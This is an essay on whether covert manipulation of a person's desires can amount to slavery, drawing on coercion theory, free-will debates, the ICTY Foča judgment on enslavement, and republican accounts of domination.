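# Manipulation as enslavement: can a person be made a slave by control over what they want?

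## The question and its terms

People usually picture slavery as forced service, in which the slave works because the master will beat, starve or recapture anyone who stops. In enslavement by manipulation, one person would covertly control what another wants and believes, so that the other would serve willingly, without the need for force or confinement. Philosophers of free will have imagined such cases for decades, political philosophers have argued over whether a contented slave can be free, and courts have had to decide whether psychological pressure alone can hold a worker in servitude. These philosophers and courts do not share a vocabulary, and much of their disagreement comes from treating separate questions as one.

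Two cases introduce most of the terms. In the first, a mugger shows a man a knife and demands his wallet, and the man hands it over. In the second, on another day, a hypnotist makes the same man want to give his wallet away, without the man noticing. He hands it over gladly and goes home pleased with himself. He suffers the same loss and makes the same physical movement in both cases.

### Coercion

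The mugger coerces the man. Coercion is getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that makes their other options worse. Most modern work on it starts from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held that one person, P, coerces another, Q, exactly when six things are true:

1. P wants to keep Q from choosing some action, A.
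2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to that claim, P will respond to A with some consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make the consequence less likely.

In the mugging, A is keeping the wallet and the consequence is being stabbed. Nozick worded his conditions to describe preventing an action, but they also cover inducing one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out.

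The sixth condition ties coercion to the victim's reasons. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money because he pities the robber. On Nozick's account, and that of most theorists since, the robber has not coerced him, because he did not act to avoid the threatened harm. The hypnotist's victim is not acting to avoid harm either, and the hypnotist never made a threat.

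Nozick's conditions leave out physical force. If two guards carry a man into a cell, he makes no choice that a threat could have influenced. Kiener recognises both physical and volitional coercion, which is more useful for discussing slavery because slaveholders have chained people as well as threatening them. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) argues that coercion rests on a large difference in power, which lets one person confine or disable another, and that threats mostly draw on that power. He focuses on lasting relationships and broad patterns of behaviour, whereas Nozick looked at one act at a time.

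A threat also differs from an offer, but the two can be hard to tell apart. In Nozick's best-known example of the difficulty, an owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason proposes to skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave does A. The proposal looks like an offer compared with what usually happens, because it improves the slave's position, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two comparisons give different answers, Nozick used the one based on the situation the recipient would prefer, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten for no reason. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the usual starting point for later work, compared the proposal with what the recipient has a right to. On both accounts the owner is making a threat, even though the beatings are routine.

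A threat changes the victim's situation but does not damage their ability to decide. A. J. Ayer argued in 1954, in an essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, that a man with a pistol at his head may still choose to disobey, but that if he gives in, the gunman has compelled him. Ayer added that this sort of compulsion does not require hypnosis. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes coercion as working through a person's capacity to deliberate, by overwhelming it with considerations that the person will find irresistible. A man being mugged, for example, weighs his wallet against his life and makes a sensible decision.

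### Manipulation, ordinary and global

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), wrote that manipulation "does not interfere with a person's options" and instead perverts the way the person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. This describes the hypnotist well, who changes the man but leaves his situation alone. It fits some everyday manipulation less well, because a friend who threatens to sulk makes one of the options slightly worse.

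Everyday cases of this kind are ordinary manipulation, which is influence by trickery, pressure or playing on emotion that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics one person might use on another, including guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgment. Philosophers have not found a definition that fits them all. If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, most of these tactics don't qualify, because the person being influenced is still thinking. If it is trickery, nagging doesn't count, because it fools nobody. Defining it as pressure includes nagging but leaves out lies told without pressure. Some writers settle for "trickery or pressure" and accept that the two may have little in common.

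Philosophers use "global manipulation" for imagined cases in which someone installs or rewrites a person's values and desires wholesale, by brain surgery, supernatural power or total indoctrination. The wallet hypnotist falls between the two kinds. His method is extraordinary, but he implants only one wish and leaves the rest of the man's character unchanged. The example is also partly fictional, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular and sometimes philosophical accounts wildly exaggerate what hypnosis can do.

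Planting a wish in someone does not seem to remove any of their options. The political philosopher Matthew Kramer disagrees, holding that people who decide in advance what someone will choose thereby shut off the other choices. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, answers him with a case he calls Brain Chip. A secretly puts a chip in B's brain and uses it to strengthen or weaken B's motives. Left alone, B would be 99 per cent likely to pick one thing; with the chip on, B is 99 per cent likely to pick another. Garnett argues that a preference is not a barrier. Someone who prefers apples can still take an orange, and a person so virtuous that they almost never do wrong remains free to do it. If B's new preference blocked the old choice, everybody's preferences would block everything they do not choose. This seems right, but then anyone who measures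 freedom by counting open options must accept the uncomfortable result that B is as free as before. Garnett concludes that B is nevertheless unfree, because B is subject to A's will. He calls the chip a form of coercion, which stretches the word beyond force and threats. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control", or covert control for short, for arranging a person's wants so that the person willingly carries out the controller's plan.

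### Why philosophers of free will imagine the extreme case

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including people's choices. If it is true, someone who knew enough about those laws and about a man's genes, upbringing and surroundings could in principle predict everything he will do, but it does not follow that anyone planned his actions.

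Compatibilism is the view that people can act freely even if determinism is true. Ayer's classic argument for it is that freedom is the opposite of constraint, not of causation, and that a caused act need not be constrained. On this account, someone who walks across a room because he feels like it acts freely, even though his walk has causes. He does not act freely if he walks under threat or from a compulsion he could not have resisted. Later compatibilists have proposed more exact conditions for acting freely, such as endorsing one's own desires or responding to reasons.

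Incompatibilists deny that anyone could act freely in a deterministic world. One of their main arguments uses a case of manipulation, in which a team of neuroscientists has set someone up to make a certain choice, yet the person meets every condition that compatibilists require for free choice. Many people feel that the choice is still not free. Incompatibilists argue that if determinism were true, everyone's choices would result from causes outside them in just the same way, so nobody would choose freely.

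That is why "manipulation" in this literature nearly always means the global kind. The argument works only if the victim passes the compatibilist's tests, and victims of Irving's tactics would often fail them. A deceived person lacks relevant knowledge, and a browbeaten person may not endorse what they end up doing, so a compatibilist could call either of them unfree without conceding anything about determinism. Conclusions about imaginary victims who pass the tests therefore do not automatically apply to someone controlled by a domineering partner or a religious group, who may have obvious defects of knowledge or judgment.

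In *Freedom*, a short answer to a question from the public, Nahmias (2009) connects the two problems. He imagines hypnotising a voter to switch from Obama to McCain. The voter feels that he really wants McCain and can give plenty of reasons if asked. Nahmias calls this "covert coercion", though it involves no force or threat. He thinks the voter lacks free will but that determinism need not take free will from the rest of us, and he admits that it is very hard to see exactly why the cases differ. He suggests that a free person takes part in forming their own thoughts and choices, with some awareness of the forces at work on them. The hypnotised voter had no part in his change of mind.

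### Free acts and free persons

Garnett uses the example of a mugging to distinguish free acts from free persons. A man who hands his wallet to a mugger is free to do so, since nothing prevents him, but he does not do it freely. Whether an act is free depends on how the person came to do it, while a person's freedom depends on what they are able to do and how they stand towards other people. The mugged man acted unfreely, but he is still a free person when he goes to work the next day.

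Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, makes a related distinction between free will and social freedom. The republican tradition he defends began with the question of what makes someone a free person. In that tradition, a free person is not subject to another's will, even a kind person's. To tell whether someone is free in this sense, we would have to know who has power over them, which an experiment on the brain could not show.

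Some philosophers reject the separation between free persons and free actions. The Stoics and Spinoza held that a free person is simply one who acts freely, meaning from reason or from an adequate understanding of things. On such views, a person with engineered desires might neither be free nor act freely, but the same might be true of most people with ordinary desires. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues from a republican position that it is more useful to talk about free choices than free persons for most purposes other than rhetoric. The distinction is still worth keeping in the study of slavery, because we can learn little about a person's condition from a single choice.

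Still, whether a person is free is not entirely separate from whether their acts are free. In another of Garnett's cases, Heart Chip, A implants a device in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and B obeys A's every whim for five years. Then the device breaks without anyone knowing, and B goes on obeying for another five. During those later years B could defy A without being harmed, so a theory that counts only what others prevent implies that B became free when the device broke. Garnett finds that implausible, because B still acts under A's orders and in fear of death. If he is right, a person is unfree when someone else makes them act unfreely enough times, even if the threat is empty, though a single robbery is far from enough.

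Ayer described a condition between coercion by threats and hypnosis. One person may gain such a habitual ascendancy over another that threats become unnecessary. The subordinate follows the other's wishes without deciding whether to, but may deliberate normally about everything else. Ayer said that such a person does not act freely, but he did not discuss whether they are a slave.

### Three questions

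Three questions apply to anyone who may have become a slave through manipulation: do they act freely, are they a free person, and are they a slave?

The mugged man shows that an unfree act does not settle whether someone is an unfree person or a slave. A free act does not settle this either, since a slave who shares her bread with a sick companion, unasked and unobserved, acts as freely as anyone does, and her owner can still sell her. Nor is every unfree person a slave. Pettit's standard examples of subjection include the servant as well as the slave. On the republican view, a servant whose employer can interfere in his life at will lacks the standing of a free person, although he may draw wages and leave when his term is up. Whether a slave can be a free person depends on the theory of freedom. If freedom is only a matter of what others prevent or would prevent, the slave of a sufficiently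 indulgent master may have a good deal of it.

Now suppose that, after the wallet, the hypnotist goes on planting whatever wishes suit him for twenty years. The man works in his house, signs over his savings and turns down every chance to leave. He does all this contentedly and has reasons ready for anyone who asks. A compatibilist might judge that the man acts freely, since he does what he wants and approves of wanting it. A court could not conclude from this whether the hypnotist holds him as a slave, because the legal definition of slavery depends on whether one person exercises powers of ownership over another. Nor could it conclude from the opposite judgment that he is a slave, since people under the influence of an advertiser or a bad friend may also act less than freely, and nobody owns them.

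## The Foča judgment: does slavery require violence or refusal?

States no longer recognise property in human beings, so a court trying someone for slavery has to decide what owning a person could mean. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, had to do this in a case from Foča, a Bosnian town that Serb forces "cleansed" of non-Serbs during the war that began in 1992. Soldiers detained Muslim women and girls there in schools, a sports hall and private homes, and raped them repeatedly. In *Prosecutor v Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic* (2002), five ICTY appeal judges upheld the convictions of two of the soldiers, Kunarac and Kovač, for enslavement as a crime against humanity.

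Kunarac and another soldier kept two women in an abandoned house for about six months and left them no control over their lives. Kovač kept four girls in his flat, two for about a week and the others for about four months. He and other men raped them. The girls had to cook and clean, and could go out only with him or his flatmate. He sold one girl for 200 Deutschmarks and two others for 500 each. The tribunal sentenced Kunarac to 28 years in prison and Kovač to 20.

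This captivity was violent throughout, so the case is not an example of slavery by manipulation. It is relevant because the defendants argued for a narrow definition of slavery and the judges explained why they rejected it. The defence argued that enslavement requires the victim to withhold consent clearly and constantly throughout the captivity. It said that the victims had been free to move about inside and outside the flat, could have escaped, and had done the housework willingly.

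### The powers of an owner

The judges worked from the Slavery Convention of 1926, a League of Nations treaty that defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". Allain (2007), in *The Definition of ‘Slavery’ in General International Law*, stresses the difference between the right and the powers. Someone with a right of ownership can have it upheld in court, but a person can exercise an owner's powers without any legal right. Those powers include possessing, using and managing a thing, taking the income from it, and selling it. Kovač exercised the power of sale when he sold three girls, although he had no legal right to sell them.

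The appeal judges approved the trial judges' list of eleven indicators to help courts recognise these powers. The indicators are control of a person's movements, physical surroundings or sexuality; psychological control; force, threats or coercion; steps to prevent escape; cruel treatment; forced labour; a claim to have the person exclusively; and the length of time involved. The judges did not rank the indicators, and they declined to list every form that slavery might take. They ruled that slavery requires no minimum period, because it depends on the quality of the relationship between the accused and the victim.

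The hypnotist from the previous section spends twenty years planting wishes in a man who works in his house and signs over his savings. He uses the man's labour and takes his income. He controls him psychologically, and by planting a wish to stay he prevents escape more reliably than a lock would. He has never hit or threatened the man. A court could convict him on the wording of the test. But psychological control is one factor in a long list, and in Foča it came with most of the others. The judges had no reason to say how much weight it would carry without them, and they limited their ruling to the case before them.

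The trial judges had also held that being able to buy or sell a person is not enough for enslavement, although actually doing so could be relevant. Nobody argued the point on appeal, so the appeal judges left it undecided. It would matter a good deal in a case where a manipulator could make someone do anything but rarely does.

### What consent can prove

The appeal judges rejected the defence's main premise, reasoning that enslavement "flows from claimed rights of ownership". A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the accused exercised an owner's powers, but not that the victim refused.

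This fits the 1926 definition, which does not mention consent, but the drafting history that Allain reconstructs is less clear. An earlier draft of the convention also covered "domestic slavery and similar conditions". The South African government objected that adults in charge of their own affairs could enter such conditions only by a voluntary act, and that "the essential element of slavery" would then be missing. The drafters deleted the phrase, officially because the definition already covered such conditions. On Allain's reading, it covered them only where someone exercised an owner's powers. Haiti's delegate tried unsuccessfully to commit states to ending "all voluntary or involuntary subjections". The drafters therefore never made refusal part of the definition, but some of the governments involved probably assumed that slavery required it.

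The ICTY judges accepted that courts may still consider consent as evidence of whether someone exercised an owner's powers over another person. If a housekeeper has her own keys and bank account and says she likes her job, for example, this suggests that her employer is not exercising those powers. The judges added that a court may presume there was no consent where circumstances make it impossible to express, and they found that this was the case in Foča.

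The presumption does not help a victim of covert control such as the hypnotised man, who can express his consent to anyone who asks. But what he says is weak evidence of consent, because the hypnotist would have made sure that he said it. The trial judges, in a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces, came closer to his situation when they listed deception, false promises and the abuse of power among the things that can make consent "impossible or irrelevant". A prosecutor could use that passage against the hypnotist, but would still need independent evidence of how the man came to want what he wants.

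Courts have convicted people of slavery for conditions less extreme than those in Foča. In *The Queen v Tang* (2008), the High Court of Australia restored a brothel owner's slavery convictions. According to Quimbee's case summary, *R. v. Tang*, five Thai women had signed contracts to work unpaid for six months to clear a supposed debt, and the owner kept their passports and return air fares. The law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers reports in *Fascinating Cases* that the women were not locked in but rarely left the brothel, and then only with permission. So agreeing to the arrangement at the start does not rule out slavery. But the women had also heard that disobedience would bring trouble with the immigration authorities, which is a threat, so even this case is far from one in which people are enslaved by being made content.

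The Kunarac judges also quoted a 1947 Nuremberg judgment, which declared that "there is no such thing as benevolent slavery", meaning that people can be well fed and comfortably housed and still be slaves. The Nuremberg judges were writing about people deprived of their freedom "by forceful restraint", and they equated slavery with "compulsory uncompensated labour". They held that slavery does not require cruelty, but since they did not say it can exist without compulsion, the quotation does not show that a hypnotist who treats his man kindly has enslaved him.

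### Control tantamount to possession

In March 2012, a group of lawyers, historians and campaigners adopted *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*, by the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, to make the 1926 definition easier to apply. The Guidelines are recommendations and bind no court. They define exercising an owner's powers as controlling a person in a way that significantly deprives them of individual liberty, with the intent of exploiting them. The controller "usually" does this by means such as violent force, deception "and/or" coercion. The definition is based on possession, so the Guidelines recommend that courts look for the kind of control over a person that people have over things, and treat sale, use and profit as evidence of it.

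As the Guidelines are worded, deception could be enough as a means. "Usually" allows for exceptions, "and/or" lets deception stand without the other two, and the Guidelines say that physical constraint is not always necessary. But the deception must produce control that amounts to possession, and most lies don't. An employer who lies about wages to attract a worker has cheated him, but the worker can leave on the first payday. A lie that keeps someone in place for years is more likely to qualify. In practice such a lie often works by frightening the victim, as when an employer tells a foreign maid that the police will shoot her if she goes outside. She faces no real danger, but she obeys out of fear, and it would be odd to say she serves willingly. It is harder to decide whether a pleasant lie, or a planted wish, enslaves a victim who is left with no desire to go.

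The Guidelines do not define "individual liberty", so it is unclear whether the hypnotist deprives anyone of it. He takes nothing away if a person's liberty consists of the options that other people leave open, but he takes a great deal if anyone under another's will is unfree. The Guidelines' examples of control without physical restraint do not settle the question. They include withholding identity documents, blocking access to the authorities and forging a new identity for someone by "compelling" a new religion or language. The last example comes close to changing a person's values, but "compelling" suggests that the person resists.

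The comparison with things helps the case against the hypnotist. An owner who chains a slave must control someone who wants to leave and may outwit him, while an object has no wishes to overcome. A controller who can adjust what his servant wants has removed the main reason a person is harder to control than an object. If possession is the test for slavery, it would be strange to exclude this more complete control because it did not require violence.

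The Guidelines' requirement of exploitation excludes some cases of control over what a person wants. Suppose the hypnotist takes no work or money from the man and plants only wishes that do him good, such as a dislike of whisky. He manages the man's life but doesn't exploit him, so under the Guidelines he does not hold a slave. The ICTY test might still cover him, because the judges required only that the accused intentionally exercise an owner's power, and the trial judges described gain to the perpetrator as "often" present. The Guidelines give the more natural result, because a man who controls someone for that person's own good is more like an overbearing guardian than a slaveholder, though his control may be wrong for other reasons.

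If the hypnotist's servant is not a slave, the lesser offences offer him little protection. Antislavery in Domestic Legislation's *Terminology*, a guide to the treaty definitions, describes forced labour as work that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty" and that the worker has not offered voluntarily. The European Court of Human Rights describes servitude as an obligation to provide services under coercion. The hypnotised man fits neither description, because he faces no penalty and offers his work gladly. Trafficking might fit better, since its means include deception and abuse of a position of power, but it also requires an act such as recruiting or harbouring the victim. The law could therefore treat a covert controller as guilty of slavery, the gravest of these wrongs, although he had committed neither forced labour nor servitude. Some lawyers would see this as a sign that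 slavery must involve coercion. It is equally possible that the people who wrote the lesser definitions never considered that someone could make a servant willing.

### Definitions with violence built in

Many scholars of slavery include violence in the definition. In 1982 the sociologist Orlando Patterson defined slavery as "the permanent violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonoured persons". People are natally alienated when they have lost the claims and ties that come with birth, such as belonging to a family that can protect them. Kevin Bales, a leading scholar of modern slavery and campaigner against it, says the two essential ingredients are control and "violence and its threat". In another version, which Allain quotes, Bales lists the loss of free will, the taking of someone's labour power, and the use or threat of violence. The hypnotised man has arguably lost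 his free will and certainly loses his labour, but he is not a slave under either scholar's definition.

Yet Patterson and Bales both signed the Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines, which describe violence as a usual means of control but do not require it. They may not have agreed with every word, but their signatures suggest that neither thought a court should acquit whenever a prosecutor fails to prove violence. Their own definitions summarise what slavery has been like across many societies, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether violence is always present or almost always present. The difference does matter when the definitions are applied to an imaginary case designed to exclude violence.

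*Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024) disputes the history behind such definitions. It attributes the idea that slavery is involuntary by definition largely to eighteenth-century abolitionists, who wanted to show that the slave trade rested on kidnapping and fraud. Before then, many legal systems let people place themselves in another's ownership. In fourteenth-century Scotland, a free man could give up his liberty in court and could not recover it in his lifetime. Patterson himself found that voluntary entry had been a major source of slaves in China, Japan and Russia, though he preferred to call it self-sale. The article argues that the modern definition has led people to play down the exploitation of those who agreed to their subjection.

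These examples show that someone can become a slave willingly, although many who did were destitute. They don't show that anyone can be kept as a slave without force. When the Scotsman changed his mind a year later, the law held him to his decision. The hypnotist's servant is different because he never changes his mind.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard thought this difference decides whether someone is a slave. In a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, reprinted as the Mises Institute's *Exchange and the Division of Labor*, he called voluntary slavery a contradiction. As long as a labourer submits willingly to his master, however completely, he is "not yet a slave". If he later wants to leave and the master uses violence to keep him, he is a slave, but no longer a voluntary one. Another chapter, published as Mises Daily's *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, gives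 the example of Smith, who promises to obey every order of the Jones Corporation for life in return for a million dollars. Rothbard would let Smith serve for as long as he likes. If Smith leaves, he must return the money with interest, but nobody may force him to stay.

Taken literally, Rothbard's test gives the wrong answer about ordinary slaves. A woman born on a plantation may have learned to accept her position and never tried to leave. Her master has never needed to use force against her, but she is still a slave, and he can sell her tomorrow. Rothbard could reply that the master would use force if she ran. That is a sensible amendment, but it makes her a slave because of what her master could and would do, whatever her state of mind. The central question in the theory of domination is how much such unused power matters.

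The amended test still clears the hypnotist if he would let the man go on the day the man asked. But Rothbard treated willing service as harmless because he thought each of us is "stuck" with control over our own mind and body. A person can transfer his labour, but he "cannot rid himself of his own will, which may change in future years". The right to leave protects Smith because it is up to him whether he comes to want to leave. The hypnotist's servant has the same right, but the hypnotist controls whether he ever uses it. Rothbard's conclusion assumes that people keep control of their own will, so it cannot simply be extended to cases of covert control, where they do not.

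### Whether consent could make slavery acceptable

Philosophers have also argued over what makes slavery wrong, and their answers affect how much a slave's willingness should count. If slavery is wrong because the slave does not consent, a truly contented slave has little reason to complain. The libertarian economist Walter Block accepts this, writing that the only problem with real-world slavery was that it was compulsory. Nozick, the theorist of coercion, asked in 1974 whether a free system would allow a man to sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would."

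John Stuart Mill had rejected such contracts a century earlier. He argued that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and because a person's choice is evidence that he finds the thing chosen desirable, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself gives up all further use of his liberty in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. A supporter of Nozick can answer that many choices close off later ones, and that it is paternalistic to decide for an adult which choices go too far.

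Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, takes a position between the two. He defines a slave as a person whose life someone else has a legal right to direct. Under the contract he imagines, the slave must obey every lawful command and cannot release herself, and the owner may use force to make her comply. Frederick suggests that some people might find fulfilment in such a life, such as a weak-willed servant who wants a master to hold him to his duties because he knows he would otherwise give up. He would therefore have courts enforce slave contracts for a fixed term, but not for life, because people make mistakes about what will fulfil them and need a chance to find out.

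Ellerman, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, thinks the debate about consent misses the point. He holds that slavery is wrong because it gives a person the status of a thing, and that even genuine consent cannot turn a person into one. A hired criminal, for example, shares responsibility for the crime with his employer however faithfully he follows orders, because he can obey but cannot turn himself into a tool. So nobody can carry out a contract to become someone's instrument, and a legal system that enforces one is pretending that a person has become a thing. American slave law showed this pretence openly. One judge wrote before the Civil War that slaves were persons when they committed crimes, but "things, not persons" for the purposes of civil law.

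Frederick replies that this takes a metaphor literally. A cat or a table cannot be a slave, so slavery must be a relation between persons, and slave societies punished slaves for crimes because they knew slaves were persons. He is right about that, but Ellerman's argument also depends on it, since he claims that the law misclassifies persons as things. Frederick needs to show that a legal right to direct someone's whole life, by force if necessary, can respect her as a person. His fixed term makes that easier to believe, mainly because the slave gets her freedom back.

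Covert control is a problem for Ellerman's argument. He traces the idea of inalienable rights partly to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who argued that nobody can truly change his opinions or feelings just because someone else wants him to. Spinoza, another of Ellerman's sources, admitted that a man's judgment may depend so heavily on someone else's words that the speaker can fairly be said to rule him, but insisted that each person's understanding remains his own. If a hypnotist could change a man's feelings at will, Hutcheson's premise would be false of that man. A criminal under such control would also be much closer to an instrument than a hired criminal is.

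Ellerman's conclusion can hold up against this better than his argument does. He condemns any practice that in effect treats a person as a non-person, with or without consent. The hypnotised man is still a person by any ordinary standard, since he plans meals, keeps accounts and gives reasons for what he does, but the hypnotist treats him as equipment.

Those who think consent can justify slavery would not defend the hypnotist either. Block's willing slave agrees to take on the role, and Frederick's signs a contract while she is still free. The hypnotist's servant made no such agreement, and he spoke in favour of his position only after the hypnotist had started work on him. Mill trusts people's choices as evidence of what is desirable to them, but if the servant's choices follow whatever suits the hypnotist, they are evidence of what is desirable to the hypnotist.

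## The contented slave of a kind master

Suppose a slave's master never punishes him and lets him spend his days as he likes. The law allows the master to whip him, sell him or send him to the fields at any time, but the master has no wish to do so and never will. The slave is happy and wants nothing to change. Political philosophers call him the lucky slave, and they disagree about whether he is free.

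A kind master's slave might be contented because his life is pleasant, or because his master has manipulated him until he wants no other life. Most of the debate concerns a master who does not manipulate the slave.

### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit holds that the lucky slave is unfree because his master could interfere with him at will. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to the Romans, who used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of his *dominus*, or master.

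Pettit counts three things as interference in a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one, and misrepresenting it. A master who locks the gate removes the slave's option of leaving. If he punishes leaving with a whipping, he replaces that option with a worse one, and if he falsely tells the slave that wolves live outside, he misrepresents it. Credibly threatening to do any of these also counts as interference.

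Someone who has the power to interfere with another person's choices dominates him whether or not he uses it. Pettit's formal definition from 2024 is that one agent dominates another in a choice to the extent that he can interfere with it "on a relatively discretionary basis", meaning with little or no difficulty or danger. This ability may last a few minutes, like a mugger's, or a lifetime, like a master's. It may also be limited to certain means of interfering, and it may face more or fewer obstacles. The lucky slave's master could interfere by any means, at any time and with almost no difficulty or danger, so he dominates the slave without ever having touched him.

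Pettit also allows that the ability varies with "how psychologically congenial they find intrusion". A master who would be sickened by raising a whip has less of it than a brutal one, so his kindness seems to reduce the domination after all. Pettit can reply that being a free person is a matter of status, which requires safeguards against other people's power, and that the slave has no protection beyond his master's good nature.

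Pettit's main argument builds on an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who compared a free person's options to open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them. If the doorkeeper's goodwill were enough to make people free, a slave could free himself by fawning on his master, which Pettit thinks is absurd.

A person can be dominated without knowing or minding. If he finds out years later that another man had power over his basic choices, he learns that he was less free than he thought. The man with the power must know about it, however, because he cannot use a means of interfering that he is unaware of. This makes domination well suited to describing covert control. Pettit contrasts it with subordination, which the philosopher Niko Kolodny considers the more serious complaint. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, one person is subordinate to another only if the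 difference in power registers with them. A servant who takes every planted wish for his own notices no such difference, so a covert controller could dominate him without subordinating him.

### Contentment that the master produces

Suppose the master has deliberately made the slave content by changing what the slave wants. If freedom were the ability to do what one wishes, this would make the slave freer, since fewer of his wishes would go unmet. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin objected that this definition, which he attributed to John Stuart Mill, would mean that a tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditioned people out of their original wishes had liberated them. Berlin granted that they might feel free, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, a former slave, felt freer than his master. But he thought the tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

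Berlin was defending negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people impose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), supporters of negative liberty now tend to say that people are free when nobody prevents them from doing anything they might want to do. On this account, contentment doesn't make a slave freer, because he would still be stopped if he wanted to leave. Some defenders of positive liberty, or control over one's own life, accept that people can become freer by wanting less, which implies that the contented slave is free.

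The revised definition counts people as unfree when a tyrant closes doors and then reconciles them to the loss, but it gives no reason to call them unfree when he leaves every door open and conditions them not to go through. Berlin did object to such conditioning, writing that to treat people this way is to deny what makes them human and to treat them as objects without wills of their own. But he wrote this while explaining Kant's ideal of autonomy, which he placed in the positive tradition.

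In the political philosopher John Christman's version of positive liberty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, a person's freedom depends on how their desires arose. A woman who wants to conform to her community's strict doctrines is free if she knew of other reasonable options, weighed them rationally and could really have taken them. She is unfree if someone imposed the desire on her by indoctrination, manipulation or deceit. Many liberals are wary of judging how people came by their desires, because respecting others can mean taking their choices at face value. That is a good reason for officials not to override what people say they want, but it does not show that the woman's history is irrelevant to whether she is free.

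Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, wrote in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". He was recalling a comparatively easy time, when he worked as a ship's caulker in Baltimore, found his own jobs and handed over his wages. Whenever his condition improved, he wanted freedom more and began planning how to get it. He thought a slave could be content only if he lost the power of reason and saw no inconsistency in slavery. In a later version of the passage, which Quotewise reproduces, he added that the arrangement "must not depend upon mere force", and that the man who takes the slave's earnings must convince the slave that he has a perfect right to take them.

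Douglass was campaigning against slavery, and his experience cannot prove that kindness never makes a slave content. But it suggests that the lucky slave is a less natural figure than philosophers assume, and that anyone who meets a contented slave should ask what his master has kept from him. The method Douglass described, keeping the slave ignorant, is also cruder than the hypnotist's, because an education might make the slave discontented. The hypnotist's servant could still want to stay after reading every book on slavery.

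### Counting open options

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think they can explain the slave's unfreedom without appealing to domination. They defend pure negative liberty, the view that a person's freedom depends only on what others prevent, or would prevent, him from doing. *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen 2020) illustrates this with an open door that someone will lock if the person in the room tries to leave. That person is unfree to leave even if he never tries. If nobody would lock the door, he is free to leave even if someone has made him want to stay, provided that a preference is not a barrier, as Garnett argues against Kramer.

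Carter and Kramer judge how free someone is overall by which actions the person could perform in combination, and how likely others are to prevent each combination. The table gives a simplified example with invented figures. Each person has three options, and the percentages are the chances that someone would block each option.

| | Moving to another town | Learning to read | Visiting a sister | Overall score out of 7 |
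|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave of a harsh master | 90% | 80% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Slave of a kind master | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.4 |
| Penniless free labourer | 60% | 20% | 10% | 3.8 |

Three options make seven combinations: each option alone, three pairs, and all three together. The harsh master's slave has chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 of finding the single options open, which add up to 0.8. If these chances are independent, multiplying them gives 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 for the pairs and 0.01 for all three together. The total for all seven combinations is 0.98, or about 1.

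The labourer scores low on overall freedom because a conductor would put him off the train if he had no ticket, and a school would turn him away if he couldn't pay the fees. Many later theorists count poverty as a loss of liberty for this reason, though Berlin did not. Moen accepts that the slave of a very kind master might have more overall freedom than some poor citizens.

The table has no column for what anyone wants, so if the kind master hypnotises his slave into loving the house, the slave's score is still 6.4. The score would fall if the master also planned to lock the gate should the hypnosis wear off, but not if he planned only to hypnotise the slave again.

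Carter and Kramer can also explain threats and flattery by counting combinations of options. If a master says that a slave who learns to read may not visit his sister, the slave can still do either but not both. A slave who has to flatter his master before every outing cannot both go out and speak his mind. Flattery therefore does not make him freer, because he could always have gone out by flattering, and having to flatter is what limits his freedom. Moen concludes that Pettit is wrong to think his rivals cannot explain such cases.

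The two views can still disagree about a slave whose master is so unlikely to interfere that his power removes almost none of the slave's options. Carter and Kramer have to say that this slave is nearly as free as other people, although Moen points out that officials would still stop the slave from voting or making contracts without his master's approval. The philosopher Fabian Wendt, whom Moen discusses, infers that slavery is wrong in itself because one person owns another, however many options the slave has. Wendt's view explains the lucky slave's position better than any measure of his freedom does, but it gives up the claim that he must be unfree.

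### Harbour's dilemma and some replies

Pettit thinks that some interference leaves people free. Citizens who share control of their laws, for example, can obey them without being dominated by anyone. He therefore needs a test for when power over people leaves them free. In one version, the test is whether the power has to follow their interests.

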